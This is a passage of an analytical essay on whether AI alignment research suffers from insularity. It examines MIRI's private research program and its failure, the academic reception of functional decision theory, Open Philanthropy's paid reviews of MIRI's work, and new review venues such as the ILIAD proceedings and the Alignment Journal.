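
Writing for journals can change the alignment problem being studied, but a group without outside readers may not find out what is wrong with its work. Two episodes at MIRI are relevant to this concern. In 2018, MIRI began keeping most of its new research private, so outsiders could not check it. It also published functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice that philosophers read and mostly did not accept.

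### MIRI's private research

In 2017 MIRI started looking for an alternative to gradient descent, which trains nearly all current AI systems by gradually adjusting the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. MIRI's staff thought that systems built this way would be too opaque to align, and they hoped to find an equally general method whose products people could understand from the start. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless staff explicitly decided to release them. It described the broad themes of the new work and said that much of the code was in the programming language Haskell, but it gave no technical content.

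One reason was speed. Staff thought someone might soon build dangerous AI, and explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders took time away from research. They also found it hard to concentrate while imagining how their work would look to others.

MIRI doubted that outsiders would benefit much anyway. Its announcement compared its research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed those intuitions in a few equations. Most scientists could safely skip the notebooks and wait for the equations, and MIRI thought its own ideas were still at the notebook stage.

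Staff also worried that a better understanding of AI would help people build more powerful systems before anyone could align them. They thought a discovery like interval arithmetic would be safe to publish, because replacing each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound limits the error but does not make the calculation faster. A discovery like probability theory might not be safe, because the people who developed machine learning relied on it, even though it cannot sort pictures of cats by itself. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind its own insights would be. Its researchers reported that this worry made them avoid whole areas of thought, and that they thought more freely in closed rooms and retreats where everyone had agreed to keep ideas private.

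These reasons do not all support the same degree of secrecy. Lack of time is a reason to skip polished papers, but not to withhold rough notes from anyone willing to read them. Fear of advancing AI capabilities is a reason to choose readers carefully, but a few trusted outsiders could still have reviewed the work in confidence. The comparison with Faraday counts against secrecy, because by MIRI's account Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work. MIRI could reply that the person who does for its work what Maxwell did for Faraday's might be a colleague, but it would then depend on its own members for the hardest step.

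MIRI listed five costs of the policy:

- It would have more trouble attracting and evaluating new researchers.
- Outside researchers would make slower progress without its insights.
- It would get less feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere.
- Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would be a social and practical burden.

Staff planned to work on the first drawback and were not very worried about the second. They expected to bear the rest in full, including the loss of feedback, which concerns critics of insularity most. These drawbacks had kept them from adopting the policy earlier.

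Readers therefore had to take MIRI's progress on trust. Soares wrote that nobody there expected the new research to die soon, and that some hoped it might lead to ways of attacking every basic alignment problem. He also said he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, the problem of how an agent can trust the successors it builds. In a footnote he wrote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually," so mathematicians did not yet have a proof to check.

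### What outsiders could learn from the failure

In December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's judgment that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the research badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong.

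Each explanation would mean something different for other researchers. If the team had carried out a good plan badly, another group could try it again. If the subject was too hard, a second group would probably fail too, unless it had more time or better tools. If the theory was wrong, anyone with similar ideas should drop them. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was true because they had never seen the theory or the experiments. Competent readers who had seen them might not have been able to tell either, but they could have looked for errors the team had missed.

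The medical researchers in Zollman's example give up on a good treatment after hearing two discouraging results. MIRI's readers heard no such results, only that Soares and Yudkowsky had become pessimistic about the approach. That was some evidence against it, since both knew the work well and had wanted it to succeed. But MIRI also reported that many people there, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Soares wrote that part of the pessimism came from how slowly the work was going compared with how soon advanced AI might arrive, so a reader who expected advanced AI later had less reason to give up.

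MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, or between $27 million and $38.5 million in total. The private program cost less, because the money also paid for public research and later for other work. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020. The program comes close to being insular, because MIRI raised money while the program was running and outsiders never got to read the results. However, MIRI had warned donors of this difficulty, and some of them may have known more than the public did.

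MIRI also deserves credit for announcing the failure. In Smaldino and McElreath's model of science, labs can publish a new finding only if it is positive. A university group can drop a project without telling anyone. MIRI told its supporters about the failure within about two years of announcing the policy, and some staff who had worked on the project left. It had kept publishing other work, including infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without taking the boundary between agent and environment for granted. But it warned that its public research was not representative of all its work, so nobody could use those papers to estimate the quality of the rest.

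In a strategy update in early 2024, MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It dated the change to 2023 and explained that its staff had become more pessimistic about anyone finding a technical solution in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than the staff had expected. The update included a dissenting note by someone at MIRI who thought research was still the organization's greater strength and wanted it to produce technical arguments for regulators and AI companies. By publishing the note, MIRI showed that it was not suppressing criticism from its members, though internal criticism does not replace criticism from outside.

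One reader asked how an organization that wanted to persuade governments could publish its main views on LessWrong instead of in journals. Another answered that academic publishing was 10 to 100 times slower than writing for the press, and that forum posts reached decision-makers surprisingly often. A third replied that reaching decision-makers was not necessarily good if the posts were wrong, and that MIRI had held its views for decades, so slow journals could hardly be what kept it from publishing in them.

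### How functional decision theory works

Outsiders could read MIRI's work on decision theory, and several philosophers did. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a rule for choosing rationally when someone else may have predicted the choice. This matters for alignment because an AI system might know its own code, and other systems might be able to predict its behavior by running a copy.

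Their main example is Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have argued about since 1969. An agent faces two boxes, A and B, and can take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1 million or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already made her prediction and left.

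According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act that causes the best results. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If the probability that it is full is *p*, taking only box B is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, whatever *p* is.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news. Given that the agent takes only box B, the box is 99% likely to be full, so taking it alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes only box B, and would do so with any predictor that was right more than 50.05% of the time.

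An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) also takes one box, but for a different reason. She thinks of her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical procedure. Two working calculators will give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's procedure, the prediction will match her choice. She considers what would happen if her procedure produced each possible answer, and the box would be full if the answer were "take one box".

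FDT and EDT agents also act differently in a second problem. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. EDT agents refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. FDT agents smoke if they enjoy it, because the lesion does not contain a model of their reasoning and would be there whatever the output of their decision procedure.

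| Theory | What the agent asks about each option | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | What would this act cause? | Take both boxes | Smoke |
| EDT | How good would the news of this act be? | Take one box | Don't smoke |
| FDT | What would happen if my procedure chose this? | Take one box | Smoke |

Yudkowsky and Soares think the last row is right in both cases, and that FDT agents get more of what they want than agents that follow either rival theory.

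### What a referee objected to

Yudkowsky and Soares sent the paper to a philosophy journal. One referee, the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz, later published most of his complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He wrote that he had recommended letting them resubmit after major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round and still had serious problems, so the editors rejected it. He thought it could probably have been published after a few more rounds, and noted that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He denied that the editors had rejected it because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders.

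Schwarz rejected the theory, but disagreement alone would not have kept him from recommending the paper, since published papers rarely convince him. He expected a paper to make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first standard.

Several of Schwarz's complaints were about exposition. The paper sometimes asked what would happen if the agent performed an act and sometimes what would happen if FDT recommended it, and the answers can differ. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay. Refusing is supposed to help by making the threat less likely, but in the cases where it helps most, there is no threat to refuse. Schwarz suggested asking the second question throughout. He also complained that the paper did not mention two similar theories, Justin Fisher's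 disposition-based decision theory and David Gauthier's proposal in *Morals by Agreement*. The version that MIRI posted names a later work by Gauthier in a list of similar ideas, but Schwarz wanted an explanation of how the theories were related.

His main technical objection was that FDT requires agents to imagine that a mathematical procedure gives an answer it does not give, which is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 equaling 7,337. Mathematicians sometimes suppose something false to show that it leads to a contradiction, but anything follows from a contradiction. Agents who reasoned this way could therefore conclude that taking both boxes would leave box B empty, full, or containing a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares agreed that they had no full account of how to reason about such cases and called this the main open problem for FDT.

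Schwarz also questioned whether FDT agents do better. The answer depends on which agents one counts. For example, in an invented version of the blackmail case, a blackmailer demands $100, exposure would cost the victim $1,000, and the blackmailer predicts correctly 99% of the time whether a person would pay. He threatens only people he expects to pay.

| Policy | Chance of a threat | Loss if threatened | Average loss |
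|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 99% | $100 | $99 |
| Never pay | 1% | $1,000 | $10 |

People who never pay blackmailers lose much less on average, which is why agents that follow functional decision theory (FDT) refuse. But anyone who has already been threatened loses ten times as much by refusing as by paying. Schwarz thinks the second comparison is the relevant one, because by then the threat can't be avoided. A reader objected that his examples were impossible, since a perfect predictor would never threaten someone who refuses. Schwarz answered that he had meant a very reliable predictor who sometimes makes mistakes. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average but did not think this made their choices rational. If he wanted to build a successful agent, he would make one that followed causal decision theory but cared about other people or was too proud to give in to blackmail.

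### MacAskill's critique and the replies

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, was only partly an outsider. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) set out to explain why many people in the rationalist community around LessWrong took the theory seriously while academic decision theorists did not. He posted the critique on LessWrong, called it sloppier than a philosophy paper, and said he was not much of a decision theorist himself.

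MacAskill's best-known example involves two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who makes only one mistake in 10²⁴ predictions, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. An FDT agent takes the left box and burns, because agents who follow that policy almost always find no bomb there and save $100. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must tell people to take the better option when they know exactly what each will lead to.

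Abram Demski of MIRI replied that an agent should be judged by how well its policy is expected to do before anyone knows what is in the boxes. By that standard, going left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of death, while going right almost certainly costs $100. Going right is the better policy only if death is worse than losing $10²⁶. Demski argued that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, so that their policies can be compared across everything that might have happened. Demski and MacAskill agree about the numbers but disagree about whether to apply them before or after the agent sees the bomb.

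Another reader on the forum pointed out that MacAskill had not specified what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, a real agent who sees one knows that the predictor has made a rare mistake. Even an agent who follows the best policy can then pay the $100. MacAskill's example works only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb, so the reader's comment improved an academic's argument.

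MacAskill also argued that FDT often fails to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, the answer that was supposed to count in its favor. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. Because she is not modeling the agent's reasoning, an FDT agent should apparently take both boxes. But people who favor taking one box usually do so because the predictor is accurate, regardless of how she makes her predictions.

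MacAskill's deepest objection was that there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and none wherever an ordinary one shows one. The two calculators compute different things if the foreign sign means "negative", but the same thing in different notation if it means "positive". He concluded that FDT was so incomplete that it was "a promissory note" rather than a theory.

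Demski answered that the vagueness was partly deliberate. MIRI had meant FDT as an umbrella term for several related theories, and the older updateless decision theory (UDT) was more precise. UDT selects the policy with the highest expected value before the agent observes anything. Demski thought it clearly optimal for problems with a single player, but conceded that it did not handle several players or uncertainty about mathematics. Pointing to UDT therefore answers the complaint about vagueness only in simple cases, while FDT was supposed to cover the harder ones.

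### Later work on the open problems

The most constructive academic response deals with the problem of impossible suppositions. Alexander Kocurek, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, prefers CDT but worked on the problem in defense of FDT. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek (2024) argues that most people never face it. Someone who does not know which procedure her brain follows can ask what would happen if her procedure, whatever it is, chose one box. This is possible because she could have had a different procedure. An agent has to suppose something impossible only when it is certain which procedure it follows and holds that procedure fixed. Schwarz had asked why Yudkowsky and Soares did not use something like this simpler question.

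An AI system with access to its own code might be certain in this way, so the difficulty remains for the agents MIRI had in mind. Kocurek thinks philosophers can solve it for those agents too, for example by treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean, but he does not claim to have a complete theory. Still, his paper shows that an academic who rejects FDT could understand it, state it more clearly and make progress on its main open problem.

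In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Radford Neal (2026), a statistician at the University of Toronto, also removes some of the motivation for FDT. He argues that realistic predictors would rely on statistical patterns, and that people facing them should take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor, however, would have to simulate a person's thoughts. On one view of consciousness, the simulated person would have the same experiences as the real one, so someone choosing between the boxes could not tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

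If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and cares how much money the real person gets, choosing one box has a 50% chance of causing a $1 million gain and a 50% chance of causing a $1,000 loss, so even a CDT agent takes one box. If both Neal and MacAskill are right, CDT and FDT agents would make the same choice in each of these versions of Newcomb's problem. Defenders of FDT would need other cases to show that it is better.

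Critics and supporters have also continued to debate FDT on the forums. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that FDT gives no definite answer in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's procedure. If the predictor's program is only similar, someone has to specify what it would have output in an impossible world where the agent's program gave a different answer. Supporters could use the correlation between the two programs' outputs, but FDT would then start to resemble EDT, which they reject because of cases like the smoking lesion.

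*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), a reply published nine days later, tries to resolve the dispute by suggesting that CDT and FDT answer different questions. Decision theorists ask which act is rational now, while people on LessWrong have been asking which acts it would have been good to commit to in advance. Both camps agree that a person who could bind herself never to pay blackmailers should do so. MacAskill had made a similar point when he wrote that FDT was not trying to do the same thing as its rivals. On this view, much of the argument came from a mismatch in terms, and translating between them earlier would have saved both camps some effort. But the translation would not settle whether someone who had made no commitment should take the box with the bomb.

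The post also bears on how new FDT is. According to the post, FDT's closest academic relative is Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", and the two make the same recommendations, aside from a theory of how to reason about alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares had cited Meacham's 2010 work. The post includes an admission that none of the academic papers it compares with FDT had been read in full, a small example of how people can rediscover ideas even when they know the right names.

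### Whether supporters listened

"Epistemic bubble" describes this episode poorly, since academic critics wrote on the supporters' own forum or on public blogs and received many detailed answers. It is harder to tell whether the supporters formed an echo chamber, whose members would not judge critics fairly. Demski and others mostly responded to the arguments. In one well-regarded LessWrong comment, however, the commenter attributed Schwarz's view to a naive intuition and explained at length why the person facing a blackmailer might be merely hypothetical. Schwarz answered that the commenter had misunderstood his post and given no argument for the disputed point.

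Readers' votes suggest that the communities differ somewhat. Bentham's Bulldog's critique scored −13 on LessWrong and +7 on the Effective Altruism Forum, while the post about commitment theory scored 61 and 3, respectively. Either hostility to criticism of a favorite theory or a dislike of mockery could explain this pattern, since the critique jokes about its opponents and the other post tries to make peace with them.

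Rejection by most academic decision theorists does not show that FDT is wrong either. They have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years, and Schwarz admitted that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares could prove their judgment about blackmail from neutral premises. The gaps that both supporters and critics recognize are better evidence against the theory. Nobody has said precisely when two procedures are similar enough to count as the same, or given a complete method for working out what would follow if a procedure gave an answer it cannot actually give.

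### Private vocabulary and hidden assumptions

In 2026, IanWS, a newcomer to alignment research, made a broader complaint by comparing agent foundations with continental philosophy, the tradition of thinkers such as Jacques Lacan. Lacan wrote in dense private terms and used algebra-like symbols that made his claims look more exact than they were. IanWS thought researchers in agent foundations also sometimes built on abstractions without stating their assumptions, and wanted them to link each theory to explicit axioms. IanWS also worried that LessWrong writers use an "epistemic status" label, which states how confident they are, as permission to promote doubtful opinions.

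Some readers thought the comparison was unfair. One pointed out that the post criticized the field for both too little rigor and too much formalism, and that analytic philosophers would be a better comparison for the formalism. IanWS agreed that the examples could have been better but replied that analytic philosophers share established terms and usually know which assumptions a colleague is making. Another reader listed several theorists who write plainly and do not fit the description.

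The complaint is partly true of functional decision theory (FDT). Its supporters have used "FDT" for one theory, a family of theories and a general attitude to commitment, so critics have sometimes attacked a version that nobody was defending. Schwarz and Kocurek understood the symbols but had trouble with a missing definition. Any competent reader could see that it was missing, because Yudkowsky and Soares had written the theory down and acknowledged the gap.

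### Ideas that outsiders took up

A related paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, did get through peer review. Soares wrote it with Ben Levinstein, a decision theorist at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. MIRI announced it in March 2017, and The Journal of Philosophy published it three years later (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). The abstract in the announcement said that CDT and EDT both face "fatal counterexamples", but the published abstract omits "fatal". Schwarz had complained that the other FDT paper treated both theories as plainly faulty although their defenders disagreed. Dropping "fatal" looks like an improvement, whether a referee or one of the authors suggested it.

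The two papers may have fared differently because Levinstein knew what philosophers expect, but this is only a guess, since they also differed in content and had different referees. Publication did not mean that academic decision theorists accepted FDT. Bentham's Bulldog at first counted Levinstein as the only one who did, then corrected this to none.

MIRI's researchers shared other work with outsiders while their main program was private. In 2020 MIRI reported that the Journal of Applied Logics had published a paper by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel on approximation algorithms, and that its research associate Stuart Armstrong had worked with three DeepMind researchers on how agents can manipulate their own learning. Work on corrigibility has spread further outside MIRI. The Berkeley group behind the off-switch game and several philosophers took up the problem, which they could do without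 MIRI's approval because the original paper stated what a solution would have to achieve and where its own attempts fell short.

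## What happened when outsiders were paid to review the work

Most of the philosophers who criticized functional decision theory read about it because the subject interested them. They discussed whether the theory was right and had little reason to ask whether it would help align AI systems. A funder can ask reviewers both questions. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, did so in 2016, when it was deciding how much to give MIRI. Alignment researchers have since started conference proceedings and a journal that pay their reviewers.

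### The 2016 review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research hard to assess because few people had the right background. It asked MIRI for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI chose five. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favored work by newer staff, which made the selection a better guide to what further hires might achieve.

| Result | Subject | Reception |
|---|---|---|
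| Proof-producing reflection | How a reasoning system can trust its own proofs | Technically impressive, according to its one outside reviewer |
| Optimal predictors | Estimating answers that take too long to compute | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence | Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements | Not an important result |
| Online learning with unbounded delays | Learning to predict when the answers may arrive very late | Not an important result |
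| Logical induction | Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements | No outside review, because MIRI had not written it up and asked for confidentiality |

All five belong to agent foundations, and none is a method for aligning an AI system. In the paper on reflection, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. They gave it a rule for concluding that a statement is true once it has shown that the statement is provable. A consistent system of this kind cannot justify such a rule for all statements from its own axioms alone, so they added assumptions about very large infinite sets. MIRI cared about this because an agent that builds a successor has to decide whether to trust reasoning as powerful as its own.

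Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the papers, two to each paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a program officer there, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, especially its relevance to safer AI, and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. The advisers and the Open Philanthropy staff responsible for the grant then met for a day to compare impressions. Open Philanthropy published most of the reviews of the three finished papers as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

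Both groups of reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from the paper on reflection. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive. This comparison covers only the five results, not everything MIRI did with its budget of about $2 million a year.

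The paper that impressed its outside reviewer had already appeared at a conference on interactive theorem proving, a field with its own experts and standards. It may simply have been the best of the five, but it was also the one an existing discipline was best equipped to recognize, which would help explain why the others did worse.

Open Philanthropy asked the academics to judge only the progress MIRI had made, while its advisers and staff judged whether the work was relevant. Most of the advisers did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced all the leading AI systems, so that scenario now looks much more likely.

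All four advisers were outside MIRI, but they had a stake in the review because they had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed safety problems that researchers could study in machine learning systems. They may have written it because they had good reasons to doubt MIRI's approach, but they were still judging a competitor to their own. The professors had no such stake, but nobody relied on them to judge whether the work was relevant. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects the longest, tended to be the most optimistic adviser about MIRI's work.

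Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It still made a grant partly because it had doubts about its own assessment, saw value in having people explore unusual approaches, and credited MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Unlike a journal deciding whether to accept each paper, a funder could support the work in case the reviewers were wrong.

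Open Philanthropy's reservations about MIRI included both parts of the insularity charge. MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia, and the funder thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. If so, MIRI's insularity had made it harder for other alignment researchers to find outside readers.

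### Why MIRI's prediction weakens the test

Before the reviews, MIRI predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the verdict is weaker evidence about its progress, because the reviewers would probably have been unimpressed either way.

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made substantial progress. Suppose also that reviewers would be unimpressed 95% of the time if it hadn't. If they would still be unimpressed 90% of the time when it had, a bad review lowers the donor's estimate only to 49%. If they would usually recognize progress, and be unimpressed only 30% of the time when it existed, the same review lowers the estimate to 24%.

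The prediction does not support MIRI's account either, since a group with nothing to show would also expect bad reviews. A group that can explain every criticism in advance shares a feature with Nguyen's echo chambers, though MIRI behaved better than that comparison suggests. MIRI (2016) linked to the reviews in its announcement of the grant and described them as generally negative. Soares wrote that the criticisms were reasonable, even where resolving a disagreement would take a longer conversation. He added that his predictions, made with low confidence, had been mostly right. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) also published the predictions and called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts had responded.

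Other features of the process affect how much we can conclude from the verdict. MIRI's staff later said they had expected the advisers to discuss technical details with them and the written reviews to carry less weight. Open Philanthropy also left out the only paper MIRI had sent that was written mainly for academics. But one reviewer was impressed by the paper on reflection, so the process could produce favorable reviews. Dewey's 100 hours, about two and a half weeks of full-time work, may not be enough to learn an unfamiliar research program, but they are far more than most referees spend. They also included some of the discussion that MIRI thought necessary, and the grant's managers still wrote that they were unconvinced "despite putting a great deal of effort" into understanding the case for the research.

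### Logical induction

Logical induction, the result that no outsider reviewed in 2016, changed the funder's mind a year later. It deals with a gap in ordinary probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. For example, calculation can settle whether some distant digit of pi is 7, so an ideal reasoner would give that statement a probability of 0 or 1. Someone who has not done the calculation needs a probability in between, and 10% seems sensible.

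MIRI's researchers treated probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. The traders are computer programs. They must be efficient, meaning that the time they need to choose each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. A trader exploits the market if its losses stay within some fixed limit while its potential gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a way of setting prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

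For example, suppose the market always charges 5 cents for a share in "this digit of pi is 7", for later and later digits, and that one digit in ten really is a 7. A trader who buys one share in each statement will make an average profit of 5 cents per share. The total profit will be about $50 after 1,000 digits and $5,000 after 100,000, and will keep growing without limit. A logical inductor's prices can't be exploited this way, so they must eventually settle around 10 cents, unless some efficient program can predict the digits better.

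The researchers proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. The algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders. Each day it sets prices at which the traders considered so far, with limited budgets, can together make almost nothing. It is far too slow to use, and its main guarantees concern the long run, so the prices may be badly wrong for a very long time.

Such a reasoner can form sensible beliefs about what a program will output before running it, even if the program is like itself. Functional decision theory needs this, but it also needs a way to work out what would follow if a procedure gave an answer it cannot give, which logical induction does not provide. The relevance of logical induction to alignment is harder to establish. Nobody builds AI systems this way, and a theory of good beliefs about mathematics does not explain how to make a neural network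 pursue what its designers intend. A supporter could answer that people need to understand ideal reasoning before they can recognize what real reasoners lack.

### The 2017 grant and the split among experts

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. This was two and a half times the previous annual rate, and the funder now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy's staff had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. They were also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because they had by then funded several other groups.

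Open Philanthropy wrote that its technical advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it skeptical of the research. It increased the grant because the review made it more plausible that MIRI's work, given how different it was from other work on AI safety, had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. A grant panel that averaged its reviewers' scores would probably have reduced the grant.

The experts disagreed less directly than the two grants suggest. The professors in 2016 had seen two earlier papers, on inductive coherence and on online learning, but not logical induction. Reviewers thought those lines of research were unlikely to be productive. According to MIRI, both papers led directly to logical induction. If the enthusiastic researcher was right about the quality of logical induction, the earlier reviewers had underestimated what the mathematics would lead to, though they could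 still have been right that it would not help with alignment.

The grant announcement does not name the reviewer or quote the review, so readers cannot tell whether the praise was for the mathematics, its relevance, or both. One favorable opinion is also weak evidence if a funder has consulted many people. If 13 experts each have an independent 10% chance of loving a result that does not deserve it, the chance that at least one of them will is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%. This reviewer's reputation makes a fluke less likely, but part of that reputation came from the funder's own circle, since the funder required, among other things, that a close adviser rate the reviewer as outstanding.

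The experts disagreed about how important MIRI's results were and whether they would help, but neither grant announcement reports any dispute about whether the proofs were correct. Hiring better referees would not have removed this disagreement. Publishing each side's reasons on relevance might have helped others see which assumptions the two sides disagreed about. Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that it planned to write up those details later. It could not have publicly reviewed most of MIRI's next results in the same way, because MIRI adopted its nondisclosure policy during the period the grant covered.

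### Proceedings for alignment theory

The ILIAD conference on mathematical approaches to alignment tried to make outside review routine. Its organizers wrote in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) that they saw substantial truth in many of the criticisms academics and alignment researchers make of each other, and that they wanted a venue that combined the strengths of journals and forums.

About 120 people attended the 2024 conference, and the first issue of the proceedings contained nine papers. The organizers took more than eight months to publish them, though they thought it should take two at most. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Such a reviewer may be able to follow a proof but is unlikely to know whether someone in another field proved the same result years ago. Because the reviewers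 were also submitters, each paper's first critics were people already drawn to the same conference.

For ODYSSEY, the second conference, held in August 2025, the organizers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for a public summary. Papers received an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, and the total came to roughly $850 per paper, according to the Alignment Journal, which grew out of these proceedings. Its founders estimate that producing a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000, so the reviews added less than 2%. First reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow, a pattern that deadlines may explain as well as money does. When the founders described the experiment, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their opinions.

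The public summaries, called reviewer abstracts, appear beside the authors' abstracts and describe what a paper adds and where it is weak. Daniel Herrmann wrote one for a paper by Abram Demski, who had defended MIRI's decision theory against MacAskill. Demski proved that, in certain decision problems, agents who follow updateless decision theory and trust themselves to take their own advice will never strictly prefer to change how they make decisions. Herrmann explained that the theorems depended on strong assumptions, that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might be disappointed, and that the framework suited updateless theories better than their rivals. He also thought the paper's definition of a fair decision problem could help the wider field compare theories.

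Comments like these usually stay between referees and authors. Readers saw Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory only because he later posted them. An abstract of this kind also partly translates the work for outsiders, who can see which parts are new and which assumptions matter before learning the formalism.

Reviewer abstracts may still be less critical than the reviews behind them. Reviewers had instructions to describe weaknesses in detail but avoid an overall verdict. Under the Alignment Journal's plan, authors who cannot accept the wording may withdraw the paper, and readers then never see the criticism. The organizers had expected conflict over the wording at ODYSSEY but reported very little. They also chose which abstracts to show as examples, so those may be better than average.

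### The Alignment Journal

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on October 22 that the journal was open for submissions. That day its homepage listed four papers under review and none published. Together, the four papers needed nine reviewers and had three. The journal planned to allow about four weeks for a first review, so it had probably published little or nothing by early December 2026. It is too early to judge the journal by its results, though people can already judge its rules and staff.

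The Alignment Journal's scope responds directly to the drift charge. A paper must make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark, which rules out many of the papers that machine learning conferences prefer. The journal also invites negative results, including failed attempts to formalize an idea, if the author can explain why they failed. Soares had complained that no AI venue wanted papers about becoming less confused, and a paper about a failed formalization comes close to that. A group that gave up on a theory could also explain in the journal what went wrong.

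To accept a paper, the editors must find that it is correct, offers insight into intelligent systems, and has value. The insight need not be strictly new, because the journal will publish good syntheses and translations. A paper has value if it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. This test is closer to relevance than most journals' criteria are, but a paper can pass it without being relevant to the alignment problem. A small group might sincerely consider a paper essential because it extends the group's own framework, even if that framework is no longer connected to the problem. To catch this, editors would have to ask why those readers need the paper.

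The Alignment Journal's founders planned to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000, and to spend about $3,000 per paper. Under one proposed formula, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 per page. That amount would double for an excellent review, and reviewers could earn bonuses for speed and for writing the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,500.

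A busy mathematician might accept such a fee to spend a few days on a paper that uses familiar tools, but not to spend a month learning a private framework first. Researchers who invent such frameworks would have to restate their results in more standard terms, or the journal would have to pay outsiders to learn the background.

The founders acknowledged that payment also creates risks. Editors might overpay their friends, some government employees and foreign students cannot accept the money, and academics might see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket donations.

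### Whether the journal is outside the circle

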